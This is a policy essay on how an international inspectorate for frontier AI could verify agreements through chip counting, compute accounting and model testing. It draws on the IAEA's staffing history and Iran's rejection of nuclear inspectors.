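# Designing an international inspectorate for frontier AI

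## What an AI inspectorate would check and who could staff it

An international inspectorate checks, on behalf of a group of states, that each of them is keeping an agreement. The best-known examples deal with weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that scholars and public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have looked to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. They are mostly concerned with frontier AI, which has no inspectorate. The term refers to the most capable systems of the day, which a small number of developers train.

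International inspectorates find facts and leave punishment to others. Wasil explains that the IAEA cannot penalise a state that breaks its obligations. It reports to the UN Security Council and to its own members, who decide what to do. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges as a member in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia holds a veto. The value of an inspectorate's findings therefore depends on whether the inspectors were competent to make them, and on whether a state that dislikes them can plausibly dismiss the inspectors as someone else's agents.

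### What inspectors would confirm

The simplest check is to count AI chips. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, so an agreement that limits training has to start with where those chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech version that states could begin at once, given access. Inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras so that none leaves unnoticed. This work requires technicians who know server hardware and auditors who can trace a chip from the factory to the rack.

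A more elaborate version needs fewer visits because each chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from the server. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. An inspectorate relying on this method would need hardware-security engineers to examine the chips.

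Undeclared chips are a separate problem. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through their narrow supply chain than search for secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking for hidden data centres as a task in its own right and includes national intelligence agencies among the means. That raises the awkward question of how much intelligence an inspectorate should accept from these agencies.

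An inspector who counts 10,000 chips in a building still knows little about what they have computed. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. This is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the developer achieves, times the length of the run in seconds. A site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. If an agreement capped training runs at 10²⁵ operations, the operator would have to hide about 29% of that work to break it.

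Inspectors could test this with a method the verification literature calls compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, check whether the results match, and add up the hours. If they can account for 95% of the work at the site above, the remaining 5% comes to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, too few for a violation. But ten such sites would leave 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations unaccounted for, which is enough for one, and Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. Headquarters therefore has to add up the remainders from all the sites, because inspectors judging each site separately would miss the violation.

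Inspectors need to have run large training jobs, or at least worked close to them, because an accountant might well accept a register full of invented jobs. They also need a mutually trusted data centre where they can re-run jobs, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The purpose of a run is harder to establish than its size. Inspectors might separate training from answering users by restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that answers can get out but the much heavier traffic of a distributed training run cannot. This would not show what a permitted run is for. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector would therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, a question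 on which competent people disagree, while a chemical inspector can often just check whether a substance is present.

Safety tests bring inspectors closest to what developers most want to protect, the model's weights. These are the very long list of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. To check a test result, inspectors have to establish that the developer tested the same model it uses, that neither side can steal from the other during the test, and that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. For the first two, Scher and Thiergart suggest using sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and show neither side the other's secrets, though they warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. The quality of the test depends on specialists, who could also do a good deal of harm with what they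 see. Finding out whether a model helps with making a pathogen requires a biologist, and finding out whether it can break into a network requires someone who could do so unaided.

Some checks need no access to a machine. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Interviewers would need the right languages and enough technical knowledge to notice when an engineer's account is inconsistent. Interviews are less likely to expose a violation that requires few accomplices, or loyal ones. But whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation, while a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue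 that physical access can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet. An inspectorate set up in the next few years would therefore probably rely heavily on its staff.

Baker and colleagues examine how to do the checking but expressly leave aside which organisations should do it. Most technical work on AI verification also leaves this question open, and the older inspectorates are the obvious place to look for answers.

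### Whose employees they would be

One option is to make inspectors international civil servants, employees of an international body who may take no instructions from any government. Article 100 of the UN Charter, the source of this rule, forbids the Secretary-General and the UN's staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and obliges member states not to try to influence them. The IAEA's statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention contain similar rules. A Chinese inspector employed on these terms would answer to the head of the organisation and draw a salary from it, but would still have a Chinese passport, probably a family in China and possibly a career to resume there.

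The alternative is secondment, in which a government or company lends a person to the international body and usually keeps paying them. This is quick and cheap for the body, and can bring in skills it could never afford to hire. But secondees still depend on the lender for their next promotion.

Whoever employs them, inspectors generally need a state's approval before they can inspect there. The inspectorate proposes named people and the state clears them, a procedure known as designation. The state can usually reject an inspector, either by refusing the name when it is proposed or by withdrawing consent later. States want this right because a foreign inspector may be a spy, but a government with something to hide can also use it to keep out the inspectors who know most.

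Member states fund an inspectorate through assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are the shares of the regular budget that states must pay, set mostly by the size of their economies. Voluntary contributions are whatever a state gives beyond that, often for a purpose it chooses. An inspectorate that relies on assessed contributions runs short of money when a large member pays late or stops paying, while one that relies on voluntary contributions gives donors a say in what the inspectors look at.

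### Three models and how often states have used them

Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted past arrangements by who inspects. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms (procedures for checking that parties keep their commitments) in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

In the most common model, states inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched what left the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In another model, the treaty creates its own body, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the OPCW, which has roughly 100 inspectors. States can also give the task to an existing organisation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did this with the IAEA, which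 now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

The number of parties to a treaty largely predicts who carries out its inspections. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and use an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share is 47.4%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer two reasons. Mutual inspections become unmanageable to coordinate as parties join, because the number of pairs grows from one with two states to 190 with twenty. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

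They do not give the counts behind these percentages, but the counts can be inferred. No whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer comes to 4.9%. The published figures fit 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, for a total of 99. The percentages are therefore most likely shares of mechanisms, so a treaty with a dozen inspection procedures counts twelve times as much as a treaty with one. A few elaborate agreements between Washington and Moscow could account for a large part of the bilateral figure.

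These numbers are good evidence that states find institutional inspectors workable in multilateral agreements and almost never use them in bilateral ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues go further and see a strong precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty, but more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use them. The published rates also combine new bodies with existing ones, so they don't help in choosing between a new AI organisation and an enlarged IAEA. Nor do they measure success, since a procedure counts equally whether it caught a cheat, missed one or was never used.

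They also found that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. If an AI inspectorate followed that pattern, many of its staff would watch screens or maintain equipment and would seldom enter a data centre.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty yet provides for inspecting AI, so it is unclear whether an agreement would have two main parties or twenty. The two states that matter most, the United States and China, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first talks had taken place. The summit in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement,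 as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis*, but it produced a plan for a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) and a channel to handle AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

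Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported terms include no inspections. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

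In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States had taken the opposite position three weeks earlier, when a White House official said it would press G20 members not to set up new regulatory organisations for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

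Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, lists four guardrails, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. It does not name a body to employ those experts. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, but its staff work for the British government, and rivals may not regard them as neutral. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in December, argues that the effort needs the support of both the United States and China. Neither country appears close to accepting foreign inspectors.

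### The choices that remain open

Governments have settled nothing, but several designs have been developed outside government, including a purpose-built organisation that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. Who employs the inspectors affects most of the other design choices. Civil servants, secondees and the employees of rival governments differ in how independent they are and how quickly an inspectorate could assemble them. Expertise is a harder problem than it was for nuclear or chemical inspection, partly because AI companies pay several times an inspector's salary and partly because the technology changes so fast that a specialist's knowledge may be out of date within two years.

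Inspectors' nationality matters more than usual because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Barring both nationalities from sensitive posts would deprive the inspectorate of much of the world's relevant experience, but having Americans and Chinese inspect each other would revive fears of espionage. Someone must also vet the people who come near model weights. A state may refuse to sign the agreement if it has no say in vetting its inspectors, but it could reject the best candidates if it alone decides.

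Another question is who pays, and how much damage one large member could do by withholding its share. The last choice concerns the head of the organisation, who approves its findings and appoints its inspectors. Rules that protect inspectors from government pressure are much less effective if a powerful state can have the head dismissed over an unwelcome report.

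## How the IAEA staffs its nuclear inspections

The IAEA's Department of Safeguards is the oldest standing inspectorate. It employs its inspectors as international civil servants and sends them out all year from Vienna and regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto. It has been inspecting since the 1960s, so its history is the best available evidence of how many people an inspectorate needs and how long they take to train.

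### Growth since 1959

The IAEA's safeguards department began in 1958 as a small division. Grumm, a former head of the department, recalled in *IAEA safeguards* (1987) that in 1959 it had five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors and nothing to inspect. The first inspection took place in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. The United States had reserved the right to check how other countries used the nuclear technology it sold them. Inspection work increased when it began transferring that right to the agency, an expansion the IAEA dates to the mid-1960s. By 1970 there were 40 inspectors, who made 172 inspections that year.

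The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and obliged its members without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards, including those they had developed themselves. The IAEA's workload grew most in 1975 and 1976, when Japan and the members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, ratified the treaty. Their facilities included many reactors, along with reprocessing and fuel plants that take much more effort to inspect. Grumm concedes that hiring and training fell behind for a while.

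The IAEA took on new sites more slowly after that, but the department kept growing into the 1980s because it was still filling posts it had needed years earlier. Budget limits then stopped its growth before it reached the size its managers thought necessary.

The table's figures up to 1986 come from Grumm, those for 2000 from the IAEA Bulletin (2001), the agency's magazine, and those for 2021 from a later IAEA publication. Most figures are rounded. "Sites" covers nuclear facilities and, in most years, smaller locations that hold some nuclear material.

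| Year | Safeguards staff | Inspectors | Other staff per inspector | Sites | Sites per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 7 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1970 | 70 | 40 | 0.8 | 160 | 4.0 |
| 1980 | 270 | 120 | 1.3 | 717 | 6.0 |
| 1986 | 440 | 190 | 1.3 | 899 | 4.7 |
| 2000 | 600 | 213 | 1.8 | 900 | 4.2 |
| 2021 | 870 | 275 | 2.2 | 1,300 | 4.7 |

For fifty years, the IAEA has had about one inspector for every four to six sites. The rest of the department has grown much faster, so inspectors fell from a majority of the staff in 1970 to less than a third by 2021. A staffing estimate for an AI inspectorate that counted only inspectors could therefore miss two thirds of the staff.

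These ratios depend on who counts as an inspector. According to the IAEA Bulletin, about half of the 600 staff in 2000 had approval to inspect, but only 213 were designated inspectors. The others were presumably managers and specialists who seldom went on inspections. Counting everyone with approval would bring that year's ratio down to one to one. Press figures vary even more. *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, from heise online, gives 350, while one press account of 2026 gives 800, which is close to the size of the whole department. The IAEA counted 848 safeguards staff from 95 countries in 2023. A recent IAEA brochure describes the inspectors as a core group of "over 275".

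### How much one inspector does

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verification activities in the field. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000, in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). With 275 inspectors, that is about 11 activities per inspector a year, roughly the same as in 1986. However, the 1986 count covers only inspections, while the recent count also includes visits to check that a plant matches its declared design, and "complementary access", which lets inspectors into places beyond the usual inspection points.

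The average of eleven visits a year per inspector understates the workload because it doesn't account for teams. If inspectors always travelled in pairs, each would take part in about 22. Field days are a better measure. The department spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or about 52 per inspector. This is consistent with the IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010), which gives a maximum of about 100 days of travel a year, in trips of up to four weeks. Inspectors spend much of their remaining time preparing visits, writing them up and evaluating the results.

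The department has coped with more material partly by installing more equipment. In 2018 the IAEA had nuclear material under safeguards amounting to about 212,800 "significant quantities", a unit based on the approximate amount needed for one bomb. By 2023 the total had risen by 11%, but the number of field verifications had risen by only 4%. Over the same period, the number of facilities sending data to the agency remotely rose from 137 to 165. The IAEA reported in 2025 that Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, expects the workload to keep growing, but *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* allows for no nominal increase in funding.

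### From applicant to inspector

Inspectors usually join in mid-career. In 2001 applicants needed a degree in nuclear science, chemistry, physics, engineering or electronics, though a degree in accounting could also be relevant. They also needed some experience of safeguards and at least six years of experience in the nuclear field, preferably in running nuclear facilities, or ten years for the more senior grade. The class of 2010 had thirteen members, including a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator, a Nigerian who had worked for British Nuclear Fuels, and an engineer with twenty years at Indonesia's nuclear energy agency.

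These requirements favour countries with large nuclear industries. In 2000, inspectors came from 69 countries, but most were from industrialised ones, which had more experienced candidates. The department has tried to widen the pool of candidates with a nine-month traineeship, mainly for young professionals from developing countries. The traineeship has trained 191 people from 75 states since 1983, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). That is fewer than five a year, and the programme prepares them to return to nuclear work in their home countries.

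New inspectors start with an introductory course, which lasted ten weeks in 2001, three months in 2010 and six months by 2025. The course has to bring recruits from different fields, such as reactor engineering and chemistry, to the same level. They learn how uranium moves from the mine to the reactor and beyond, what the agency's agreements entitle an inspector to see, how to audit a plant's records, and how to use seals, cameras and radiation detectors. The 2010 class took written and oral exams and finished with a practice inspection at a working nuclear power plant. In this exercise, recruits audit the plant's records, verify its fresh and spent fuel, and report their findings as they would after a real inspection.

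The department relies on member states for realistic training sites. In the year to June 2025 it ran 78 training courses for its staff, counting repeats, and held 34 of them outside Vienna, mostly at member states' nuclear facilities. An AI inspectorate would need similar sites, but a developer may be less willing than a power company to let trainees practise on its equipment.

Recruits then go into the field with experienced inspectors, provided the states concerned accept them. Within a year or two they take further courses on measuring instruments and on plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, where the material is harder to track than in a reactor's sealed fuel. Inspectors who are ready for more responsibility can become country officers, who each follow the nuclear programme of one or more states. The department teaches them how the parts of a national programme fit together and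 which combinations could lead to a bomb.

It therefore takes at least about eight years for a graduate to become an experienced inspector. Most of that time is spent in the nuclear industry, and the IAEA does not pay for it. An AI inspectorate could not set the same entry requirement, because very few people were training large language models six years ago.

The IAEA's statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, and it generally hires professionals on fixed-term contracts, usually for three years at first. But many inspectors seem to stay much longer. Eleven recruits completed the introductory course in the year to June 2025, and another eleven started it in March 2025. If the department trains between 11 and 22 people a year and keeps about 275 inspectors, the average inspector serves for 12 to 25 years. The estimate is rough because classes vary in size and returning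 inspectors may skip the course, but the 2010 figures (13 recruits, 250 inspectors) also give an average within that range. Long service suits nuclear inspection because reactors run for decades. It would be less of an advantage in AI, where an inspector might need retraining several times in a single contract.

### What Iraq changed

Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked what states had declared, and critics questioned whether that was enough. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it justified the attack partly by casting doubt on what IAEA safeguards could detect. Grumm, writing in 1987, considered the accusation unfounded and described the agency as an "impartial international auditor".

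After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme to enrich uranium and build a bomb while the IAEA regularly inspected the material Iraq had declared. More careful auditing would not have exposed most of this. The department needed people who could notice what was missing from a declaration, and it began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led to a new training curriculum.

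The new courses taught detective work more than accounting. In one, inspectors learned to wipe surfaces with cloth swipes, which laboratories can search for traces of undeclared nuclear work. Another covered "proliferation indicators", the equipment and other signs that suggest a hidden enrichment plant or, to a limited degree, work on a weapon. A third trained inspectors to observe a building, remember what they saw and work out whether it matched the state's declaration. A four-day workshop covered combining inspection results with other information in a single report on a state. Later additions covered satellite images and the wider access that states grant under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement the IAEA drew up in 1997.

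The agency taught its inspectors to be suspicious, but it mostly kept hiring the same kinds of engineers and physicists. In 2001 the minimum requirements were still nuclear and technical, and only about 7% of inspectors had a background in disciplines such as accounting, economics or business.

The reform probably also explains much of the department's growth in staff other than inspectors. Between 1986 and 2000 the department added about 160 people, only 23 of them inspectors by the table's count. That split is less reliable than it looks because the definition of an inspector is uncertain, but searching for undeclared activity does require many more people doing desk work.

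Most of the IAEA's field verifications are still routine checks. The agency made 183 complementary access visits in 2018, up from 140 the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. That was 6% of its 3,011 field verifications. An AI inspectorate that hired only people to count declared chips and audit registers of training runs would be limited to checking declarations, much as the IAEA was in 1990.

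### Work away from the sites

The information inspectors bring back goes to a State evaluation group, a team from across the department that considers everything the agency knows about one country. The group also works out the routes by which that country could obtain material for a bomb and how long each would take. Routes that take two years or less count as short. Shorter routes and more sensitive material get more checking. This analysis, done in Vienna, largely determines inspectors' travel schedules.

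Some of the analysts work mainly from public sources. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) describes a database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and ranks them by likely relevance. Each analyst has a portfolio of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries and correcting their labels. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or developer. Other analysts study satellite images. The agency acquired more than 2,800 of these in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023.

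Statisticians check whether the material in a plant adds up. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 120 kg. It should have 480 kg left, but the measured amount is 476 kg. The missing 4 kg is half a significant quantity of plutonium. The gap is unremarkable if the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 kg, but if the standard deviation is 1 kg, the gap is four standard deviations and someone has to explain it. An inspector at the plant can take the measurements, but judging them requires the records of earlier years and an understanding of how each instrument errs. Compute accounting, the equivalent check on training runs, would need similar specialists to decide whether unexplained chip hours came from sloppy record-keeping or a hidden run.

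The agency has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, for analysing nuclear material and environmental samples. It also sends samples to a network that had 26 qualified laboratories in mid-2025, including some in the United States, Russia and China. The agency regularly compares different laboratories' results on the same kinds of analysis, so it has a fair chance of detecting an error or a falsified result at one of them. The network is a useful precedent for tests of AI models that no single country's laboratory could carry out to everyone's satisfaction.

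By mid-2025 the department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment, bought for more than €259 million, deployed at headquarters and in 59 states. Technicians prepare instruments in workshops in Vienna, and a separate laboratory checks returning equipment for radiation. Some technicians travel to install and maintain the nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. The department reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems work more than 99.9% of the time. This reliability has been particularly valuable in Ukraine, where the war has kept inspectors away from some sites.

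Software now does some of the footage review. By mid-2025 the department had authorised image-recognition software for surveillance recordings at seven facilities in Canada. At a workshop in January 2025, outside specialists and agency staff discussed how much more of the work AI could do. The workshop summary, the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, concludes that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the technical part of that judgement may not last. States may still insist that a person they can question be responsible for any finding against them.

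### Experts on loan from member states

The department also relies on staff seconded by member states. States lend it specialists, called cost-free experts, at their own expense, and lend junior professional officers in a similar way. For the AI workshop alone, the agency thanked Germany and Russia for providing staff of both kinds.

Most of this help comes through national support programmes, in which a state offers the department experts, equipment, research or access to its nuclear plants. The American programme was already running in 1977. Reports listed by ISPO, the American office that manages it, show that by 1978 it was advising the agency on planning its training and staffing its information system. The agency set up its own training section two years later. By 2004 the IAEA had 17 national programmes and one from the European Union. In mid-2025 it had 23 national programmes and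 one from the European Commission, with 281 tasks under way between them, more than 60 of them on training.

These programmes give the agency access to skills it could not keep on its payroll. It may need a designer of laser sensors for two years, or someone who knows how a particular type of enrichment plant works, and such people often have permanent jobs in national laboratories. In the IAEA's *DIS Programme*, a plan for its work with outside partners, the department calls their support "crucial" for new inspection equipment, for the analysis of samples and even for keeping states' information confidential.

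One objection is that donors gain influence through the loyalties of the people they lend, and can steer the department towards the problems that interest them by choosing what to support. An expert who helps to protect confidential information is also well placed to learn how to gain access to it.

One recent task shows how deep such influence could go. The department needed a model of a secret nuclear facility, with standard times for each process, to estimate how quickly a state could make material for a bomb. Experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped define it. The model helps the agency decide how intensively to check each country, so a state that faces more inspections could complain that its rivals' experts had helped set the standard. The agency could reply that only people who have worked with this technology know how long it takes, and that the group included both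 Americans and Russians, who were unlikely to agree on a bias. Agency staff also evaluate each state, and several levels of management review the resulting plan.

None of this proves that a donor has distorted a finding, but people can easily suspect it because the donors are also parties to the disputes. In a statement to the agency's board in June 2026, the EU (2026) said that it provided "considerable support" to safeguards through its programmes and accused Iran of failing to cooperate with inspectors.

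The IAEA has many donors of experts, including governments that distrust each other, and this is its best protection against depending on any one of them. If one withdraws an expert or pushes an agenda, the agency can often turn to another. An AI inspectorate would have fewer alternatives, because most people with experience of training frontier models work for a handful of American and Chinese companies. Cost-free experts would be the quickest way to start the inspectorate, but they would come from the organisations it was supposed to inspect.

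## Iran and the right to reject inspectors

Designation gives every inspected state some control over who inspects it, and Iran has used this control repeatedly since 2006.

### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

The IAEA settled the basic procedure for accepting inspectors before it had made many inspections. *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), a memorandum from its Director General, gave a state 30 days to say whether it accepted a proposed inspector and let it object later. The memorandum was only a guide for negotiators, but most of its terms reappeared in INFCIRC/153, the model for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this model, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the Director General sends the state the proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state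 has 30 days to answer. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the inspector, and the state should issue a visa as quickly as possible.

If the state refuses a proposed inspector, the agency has to propose someone else. The state need not give a reason. It can also object at any time after the designation, and the agency then withdraws the inspector at once. A state can even block a designation by not replying, because the Director General can designate only officials whom the state has accepted.

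The Additional Protocol made silence count as acceptance, reversing the earlier rule. In the version for members of the European Community, the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), an inspector counts as designated unless the Community objects within three months. The agency may assume that its notice arrived seven days after it was sent by registered mail, so failing to acknowledge the letter doesn't delay the deadline. Visas must be issued within a month of a request and last at least a year. The protocol protects the agency much better against delay than against rejection, since the Community can still have a designation withdrawn afterwards.

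The remedy for repeated refusals is political. If they would impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors, which can call on the state to act. If the board finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. No rule sets how many refusals are too many, and refusing the agency's only specialist in some process could do more harm than refusing ten generalists.

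The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets states refuse inspectors without giving a reason, but it restricts when they can do so. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW sends each member a list of proposed inspectors, and anyone the member has not refused in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list counts as designated. A later objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state may not seek to remove anyone on the team.

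The IAEA names its inspectors when it gives notice of a visit, usually a day or a week ahead, and its model agreement does not exempt announced visits from a state's right to reject inspectors. A state that sees an enrichment specialist among the names could therefore object before the team arrives. A member of the OPCW would have to let that specialist finish the inspection, although it could have the person removed from its list a month later.

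Members of the OPCW must also accept enough inspectors for the organisation to rotate them. If refusals leave too few, or otherwise hamper its work, the Director-General takes the matter to the Executive Council, a committee of member states. Losing a few scarce specialists could count as hampering the work, though the council has no fixed penalty to apply. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, bars citizens of the state that requests an inspection and of the state that receives it from joining the team.

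### Iran's refusals up to the 2015 deal

In 2006 Iran barred Chris Charlier, the Belgian who led the IAEA's inspection team there. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions, it barred 38 inspectors at once. The IAEA replied that it still had enough people to do the work. That was probably true, but a team that loses its leader and 38 inspectors within a year also loses much of its knowledge of the sites.

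In June 2010 Iran barred two more inspectors, accusing them of falsely reporting that equipment was missing from a laboratory in Tehran. The agency stood by them and their work. Later that year it complained that Iran's repeated objections to experienced inspectors were hampering inspections. The two were a small share of the inspectors on the list, but Iran had barred them over something they reported, and their colleagues could conclude that the same might happen to them.

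Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran undertook to raise its list of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months of the deal taking effect. It also promised long-term visas and working space at nuclear sites. On nationality, it agreed only that it would "generally" allow inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. That left out Americans and Canadians, whose countries had had no such relations with Iran since 1980 and 2012 respectively. The agency gained a large pool of inspectors, but without nationals of the United States, which has more experience of nuclear weapons and enrichment than almost any other country.

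The promise covered the number of inspectors Iran would accept but not their skills. Iran also kept its right to object to individual inspectors. In 2019 it withdrew one inspector's accreditation after alleging that a test at the entrance to the Natanz enrichment plant had found traces of explosives on her. The agency disputed Iran's account.

### The withdrawals of 2023

In September 2023, after Western states criticised Iran at the Board of Governors, Iran withdrew its consent to several inspectors at once. According to press reports, there were eight, from France and Germany. Iran said it was responding to Western governments' political use of the board, and did not accuse the inspectors of any specific misconduct.

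Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country, including people with unique knowledge of enrichment. If the eight inspectors removed were a third of that group, it had about 24 members. If the full list then had 130 inspectors, the lower end of the range in the 2015 deal, Iran would have removed about 6% of all its designated inspectors but a third of the most experienced. It would still have met the target number after accepting eight beginners in their place.

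Experience matters a lot when inspecting an enrichment plant. In January 2023, during an unannounced inspection of the underground plant at Fordow, the IAEA discovered that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring it. The change affected how the plant could produce highly enriched uranium, and an inspector who had seen few such plants might have missed it.

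Iran later said it would consider accepting four more experienced inspectors, but by early 2025 it had not accepted them. The IAEA report *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) treats the withdrawal of experienced inspectors as one of the obstacles to verifying that the programme is peaceful. The Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped applying in February 2021, would not have prevented the withdrawal, because it allows a state to end an inspector's designation at any time.

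### From refusing inspectors to refusing inspections

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to pull out all its inspectors for their safety. Iranian officials and media accused Grossi of bias and inspectors of passing secrets to Israel. A member of parliament said that suspicious chips had turned up in inspectors' shoes, but gave no evidence. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

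In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. According to the IAEA's November 2025 report, inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, but to none of the seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material. Iran told the agency that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council. Officials who had once vetted inspectors were now, in effect, vetting each inspection, so a designated inspector could do little without their approval.

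Inspectors' expertise depends on access, as a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025 and agreed to an immediate visit, which the agency cancelled when the attacks began. No inspector has been there, and the agency does not know exactly where the plant is, so experience at Natanz or Fordow would not help much.

The question of American inspectors came back in June 2026, when Washington and Tehran signed an interim agreement after a second war. US envoy Steve Witkoff told American officials that a side letter between Iran and the agency invited Grossi to Iran and would let him bring US nuclear inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), which cited the Associated Press. The agency did not respond to a request for comment, according to DT Next's *Trump envoy tells lawmakers Iran will invite IAEA*. It is unclear from the reported wording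 whether the inspectors would be Americans on the agency's staff or experts working for the US government. Either group would bring knowledge that Iran had kept out since before 2015. But Iran could much more easily dismiss a finding by employees of the US government, which had bombed it.

Iran's foreign ministry denied within a day that it would invite the agency to inspect its nuclear sites, according to *Iran rules out IAEA inspections of war-damaged nuclear sites* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Three days later, US Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran had agreed to let the agency's inspectors back in, according to Axios' *Iran to allow UN nuclear inspectors back in, Vance says* (2026). Grossi insisted that inspections were "going to happen", Yamaguchi and Gambrell reported in *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). The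 same day, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that access to the attacked sites would have to wait for a final peace deal, according to DW's *Iran minister says access to nuclear sites only after final deal* (2026).

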